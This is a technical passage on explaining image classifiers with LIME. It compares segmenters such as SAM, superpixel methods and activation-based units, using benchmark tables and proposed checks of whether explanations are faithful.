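- 1,015 frames from gallbladder operations, in which surgeons outlined structures such as the liver and the gallbladder
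- 28,868 chest X-rays, with 14 anatomical structures such as the heart and the left clavicle
- simulated maps of matter in the universe, in which cosmologists look for dense clusters and large, nearly empty voids

For the medical images, the benchmark compares each automatic region g with every expert region g* and keeps the highest Jaccard coefficient. Each pixel then receives the average over the regions that contain it, or zero if no region does. The FIX score is the average over all d pixels:

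$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g \in G_i} \max_{g^*} \frac{|g \cap g^*|}{|g \cup g^*|}$$

G_i is the set of automatic regions that contain pixel i. The maps of matter have no expert outlines, so their score depends on how close a region is to being all void or all cluster.

| Regions | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Maps of matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as one region | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
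| Random regions | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Equal squares | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| SAM | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |

SAM scores higher than the superpixel methods on the surgical frames, but treating the whole frame as one region scores higher still. By the benchmark's formula, that single region's score equals the share of the frame that the largest expert region fills. This share must be about 46% in these frames, so the benchmark rewards very coarse regions. A single region would be useless for an explanation, as the crab example showed.

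Quickshift is slightly ahead of SAM on chest X-rays, but this comparison is weaker evidence because Jin and colleagues couldn't find a dataset with both disease labels and anatomical outlines and took the outlines from another trained network. On the maps of matter, random regions score as well as any of the methods, so this dataset can't be used to rank them. SAM's knowledge of everyday objects therefore seems to help on one of the three datasets.

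Gaps between its masks also lower SAM's score if Jin and colleagues scored the masks unmodified. *T-FIX* (2025), which extends the benchmark to text explanations, notes that adding a region where there was none always raises the score. DSEG-LIME fills the gaps, so it might score somewhat better.

FIX measures agreement with experts, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. A segmenter with a perfect score on chest X-rays would outline every organ and bone but might not have a separate segment for a mark left by the X-ray equipment. If a classifier relied on that mark, the explanation would attribute the prediction to the organ behind it, as happened with the horse.

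### Cues without an outline

When LIME hides an object's segment, it hides the shape, colour and texture together. A whole-cat segment therefore scores high both for a classifier that recognises tabby cats by their shape and for one that recognises them by their striped fur and would give the same label to a striped cushion. With superpixels, many perturbed pictures show scattered patches of fur without the cat's outline. A high output on those pictures suggests that the fur is enough, although LIME's final scores don't show this.

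SAM usually returns masks of things, so the fur of a cat seldom gets a mask separate from the cat. This matters because convolutional classifiers tend to rely heavily on texture. SAM's masks have this limitation whether SAM itself relies on shape or texture, which researchers disagree about. *TextureSAM* (2025) describes SAM as relying on shape, since it is built on a vision transformer, and trains it to respond more to texture. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that SAM uses mainly texture, and point out that transformers' preference for shape in classification may not extend to segmentation.

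Some cues extend across several segments. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, found that Score-CAM, a heat-map method, sometimes highlighted the darkened edges of photographs. An explanation built from objects would have to divide the effect of such an edge among the sky, the grass and anything else that touches the border. They also cite medical studies in which heat maps highlighted patches, bubbles and ruler marks. These have outlines, but a ruler mark on a skin lesion can end up inside the lesion's segment.

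### Masks that change when the prediction doesn't

Some changes to an image can affect the segmenter while hardly affecting the classifier. In *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested the original SAM on 11,186 images from its own training collection and 200 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. They prompted SAM with one point inside an object and kept the best mask it returned. On undamaged images, the Jaccard coefficient, averaged over the object and its surroundings, was 0.954 for SAM's own collection and 0.782 for KITTI. The first figure overstates SAM's accuracy because SAM itself generated nearly all of the masks in that collection.

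They then damaged the pictures in 15 ways, such as adding noise, fog or blur. Most kinds of damage lowered the coefficient on SAM's collection by less than 12%, even at the highest of five levels, and zoom blur did the most harm. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. An attacker using SAM's public weights could lower the coefficient by up to 0.352 by changing each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

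Small changes to a mask can affect an explanation more than these averages suggest, because SAM's automatic generator keeps or discards whole masks. Suppose a horse's mask has a stability score of 0.951, just above the default threshold of 0.95. Saving the photo again with more compression lowers the score to 0.949, so the generator discards the mask. Filling the gap then divides the horse's pixels among neighbouring units, such as the grass. The classifier may still give "horse" a score of 0.9, but the explanation now highlights the grass.

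We don't know how often noise changes the region an explanation highlights without changing the classifier's output. It is probably uncommon on Knab and colleagues' pictures, because noise hardly changed their preservation and deletion counts. But those counts don't measure whether the explanation highlighted the same region before and after the noise. One could test this by explaining slightly altered copies of each picture and comparing the highlighted pixels, using only the copies on which the classifier's output stays the same.

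### SAM masks as a yardstick for other explanations

Somani and Prasad used a segmentation network as a standard for judging heat maps. They wanted to know whether explanations of a classifier can replace hand-drawn outlines when training a segmentation network. They compared the explanations with masks from SAM 2, measuring *coverage*, the share of the mask that an explanation highlights, and *spill*, the share of the explanation that lies outside the mask. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photos, Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the mask on average. In many cases, at least 30% of what LIME and SHAP highlighted lay outside it.

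These figures are useful for training segmentation networks, but they don't measure faithfulness. If the horse covers 40,000 pixels and the stamp 400, an explanation that correctly marks only the stamp has a coverage of 1%, while a misleading one that marks the whole horse has 100%. Neither has any spill, so the misleading explanation scores better. DSEG-LIME would have an unfair advantage in this test because its units come from the same family of networks as the reference masks. Somani and Prasad agree that a faithful explanation can be a poor outline, and that SAM 2 makes strong assumptions of its own.

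Another result from Somani and Prasad shows how strong those assumptions are. They combined the heat maps of several methods and used the points with the highest and lowest values as prompts for SAM 2. The resulting masks reached 78.4% on Pascal VOC's standard overlap measure, compared with 79.4% for a network trained on full outlines. The heat maps marked only parts of many objects, and Somani and Prasad credit the result to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend these incomplete cues. A DSEG-LIME explanation may owe its complete outlines to SAM in the same way.

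### What the classifier still decides

SAM draws the units, but every score comes from the classifier's outputs. A unit can't get a high score if hiding it never changes the output, however clear its outline. In the horse photo, the score of 0.8 correctly shows that the classifier relies on something inside the horse's outline, but it isn't evidence that the classifier relies on the horse itself.

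Object segments can also reveal the role of context, provided that context can be outlined. Knab and colleagues used DSEG-LIME to explain why CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, classified a photo as "Land mammal". DSEG-LIME ranked the deer first but also highlighted the mountain behind it. A method that only traced the labelled object would have left out the mountain.

Superpixel methods also make assumptions. Because SLIC relies on colour, it hid most of the identification codes on the scanned documents that Telnoff and colleagues studied, and in Pihlgren and Främling's tests the region borders mattered even when no segmentation network drew them. The objection therefore applies to every method that hides regions. However, people prefer whole objects, so they are less likely to question a wrong explanation that highlights a whole horse than a superpixel error, which often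 looks arbitrary.

Refining the segments is a better reply, but it doesn't always work. DSEG-LIME's second round splits the highest-scoring unit, here the horse, so a stamp of 600 pixels could become a unit. However, DSEG-LIME still assigns horse pixels that belong to none of the parts to the nearest unit. If SAM found no other part of the horse, the stamp's unit would include most of the horse, and the explanation would highlight the horse again. Keeping the leftover pixels as a separate unit would prevent this.

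### The random-weights check

Knab and colleagues tried to test whether the segmenter biases their results. They gave the classifier random weights and counted the pictures on which its prediction changed when they reintroduced the explanation. A higher count is supposed to be better. These are the counts out of 100 for plain LIME:

| Classifier | DSEG-LIME | Superpixel methods |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 74 | 67–70 |
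| ResNet-101 | 85 | 81–92 |
| ViT-384 | 84 | 86–89 |
| ConvNext | 92 | 79–83 |

The DSEG-LIME paper concludes that the segmentation algorithm's bias doesn't inherently affect any of the models. DSEG-LIME's lead of 4 to 7 pictures on EfficientNetB4 could easily be chance. It has a clear lead on ConvNext, falls within the range of the superpixel methods on ResNet-101, and comes last on the transformer. In a companion check on EfficientNetB4 that shuffled the classifier's predictions, DSEG-LIME scored 86 and the superpixel methods scored 76 to 87.

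Even a large and consistent lead would show little about the objection. Randomizing the classifier's weights changes the scores, but SAM returns the same masks because they don't depend on the classifier. The watermark detector could pass the check too. With scrambled weights, it would no longer respond to the stamp and the horse's score would change, but the original explanation would still be misleading. The check can catch a method that ignores the classifier altogether, but LIME doesn't do that with any segmenter.

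Researchers could test whether the position of SAM's borders matters by laying its masks from one photo over another and running LIME on the misplaced segments, which have realistic sizes and shapes but no relation to the objects. If these explanations did nearly as well on the deletion check, the advantage of SAM's segments would come mostly from their size and shape, not from where their borders lie. Researchers could also train a classifier to rely on a planted watermark, then count how often each segmenter isolates it. This would test whether segmenters miss features that the classifier uses.

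### Units from the classifier's own activations

If the trouble is that SAM never sees the classifier, the classifier could supply the units. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, do this with a method called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS):

1. Run the picture through the classifier and record the activations at several depths.
2. Enlarge each layer's activations to the size of the output, so that every pixel has a list of numbers from each layer.
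3. Scale each list to length 1 and divide it by the layer's number of channels plus one. Otherwise the deep layers, which have the most channels, would have too much influence.
4. Join the lists and group the pixels with k-means, usually into five clusters.

Boubekki and colleagues applied NAS to classifiers trained on STL-10, a set of small images in ten classes, none of them "person". In a photo of a woman next to a car, NAS with its usual settings put her in the same unit as the wheels. With ten clusters, she became a separate unit. They interpret the grouping with the wheels to mean that she matters little to a classifier that never had to recognise people. SAM would probably outline her whether or not she mattered to the classifier.

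Grouping the activations from all the training photos of birds into ten clusters produced one cluster that contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, and in one photo a watermark. The network apparently represented the watermark similarly to parts of a bird. SAM's masks couldn't have revealed this, because they contain no information about the classifier. But hiding the whole cluster wouldn't isolate the watermark's effect, because the cluster also includes the birds' real features. Splitting each cluster into connected pieces would help, unless the watermark touched one of those features.

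There is less evidence that NAS improves explanations. Boubekki and colleagues averaged existing heat maps over its units instead of using the units in LIME. When they removed the least important units first, NAS and SLIC gave similar results. NAS made the heat maps better at locating birds, by as much as 21 percentage points on the strictest measure, but that measure compares the map with a box around the bird. In one photo, a search for the best removal order hid the bird first, and the classifier still recognised it by the shape of the hole, so units built from activations can also reveal an object's outline when they are removed.

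Like EAC, NAS needs access to the network's internals. K-means gives slightly different borders on each run, and the number of clusters and the choice of layers change the units. A run with all the layers takes about 16 to 27 milliseconds per picture on a graphics card, so repeating it is quick. The units also differ between classifiers, which suits an explanation of one network but makes it harder to compare two networks on the same picture.

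### Specialised segmenters, drawn regions and second opinions

For medical images, the obvious choice is a segmenter trained for the domain, such as Kong and colleagues' SAM fine-tuned for ultrasound. It should miss fewer organs and tumours. But it can't be relied on for branching structures, where fine-tuning failed, and it may make the classifier's shortcuts harder to find, because training a network to outline tumours doesn't teach it to outline a ruler mark beside one.

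LIMEcraft lets a user outline the ruler mark or the watermark, and no other method here tests a particular suspicion as clearly. In the horse photo, the outlined stamp would score 0.8 and everything else zero. But the misleading explanation gives the user no reason to outline the stamp.

Running LIME with several segmenters can suggest that only part of an object matters to the classifier. If SAM gives a 40,000-pixel horse a score of 0.8 and SLIC gives one 9,000-pixel patch of its flank the same score, the other 31,000 pixels seem to add nothing, and the user knows to look for a smaller cue in the flank. It's better to compare the results side by side than to average them. Heat-map methods such as XRAI and SWAG combine segmentations by averaging gradient-based pixel scores over several superpixel divisions of the image. For the horse, averaging would produce a bright patch on a moderately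 bright animal, which a reader might take for a particularly important part of it.

On Knab and colleagues' hardware, LIME on EfficientNetB4 took 28.5 seconds per picture with SAM and 16.1 with SLIC, so checking a SAM explanation against a SLIC one adds a little over half to the running time. The check needs two different kinds of segmenter. SAM and SAM 2 would probably both include a stamp on a picture of a horse in the horse's segment, so their agreement would not show whether the classifier had learned to recognise horses.
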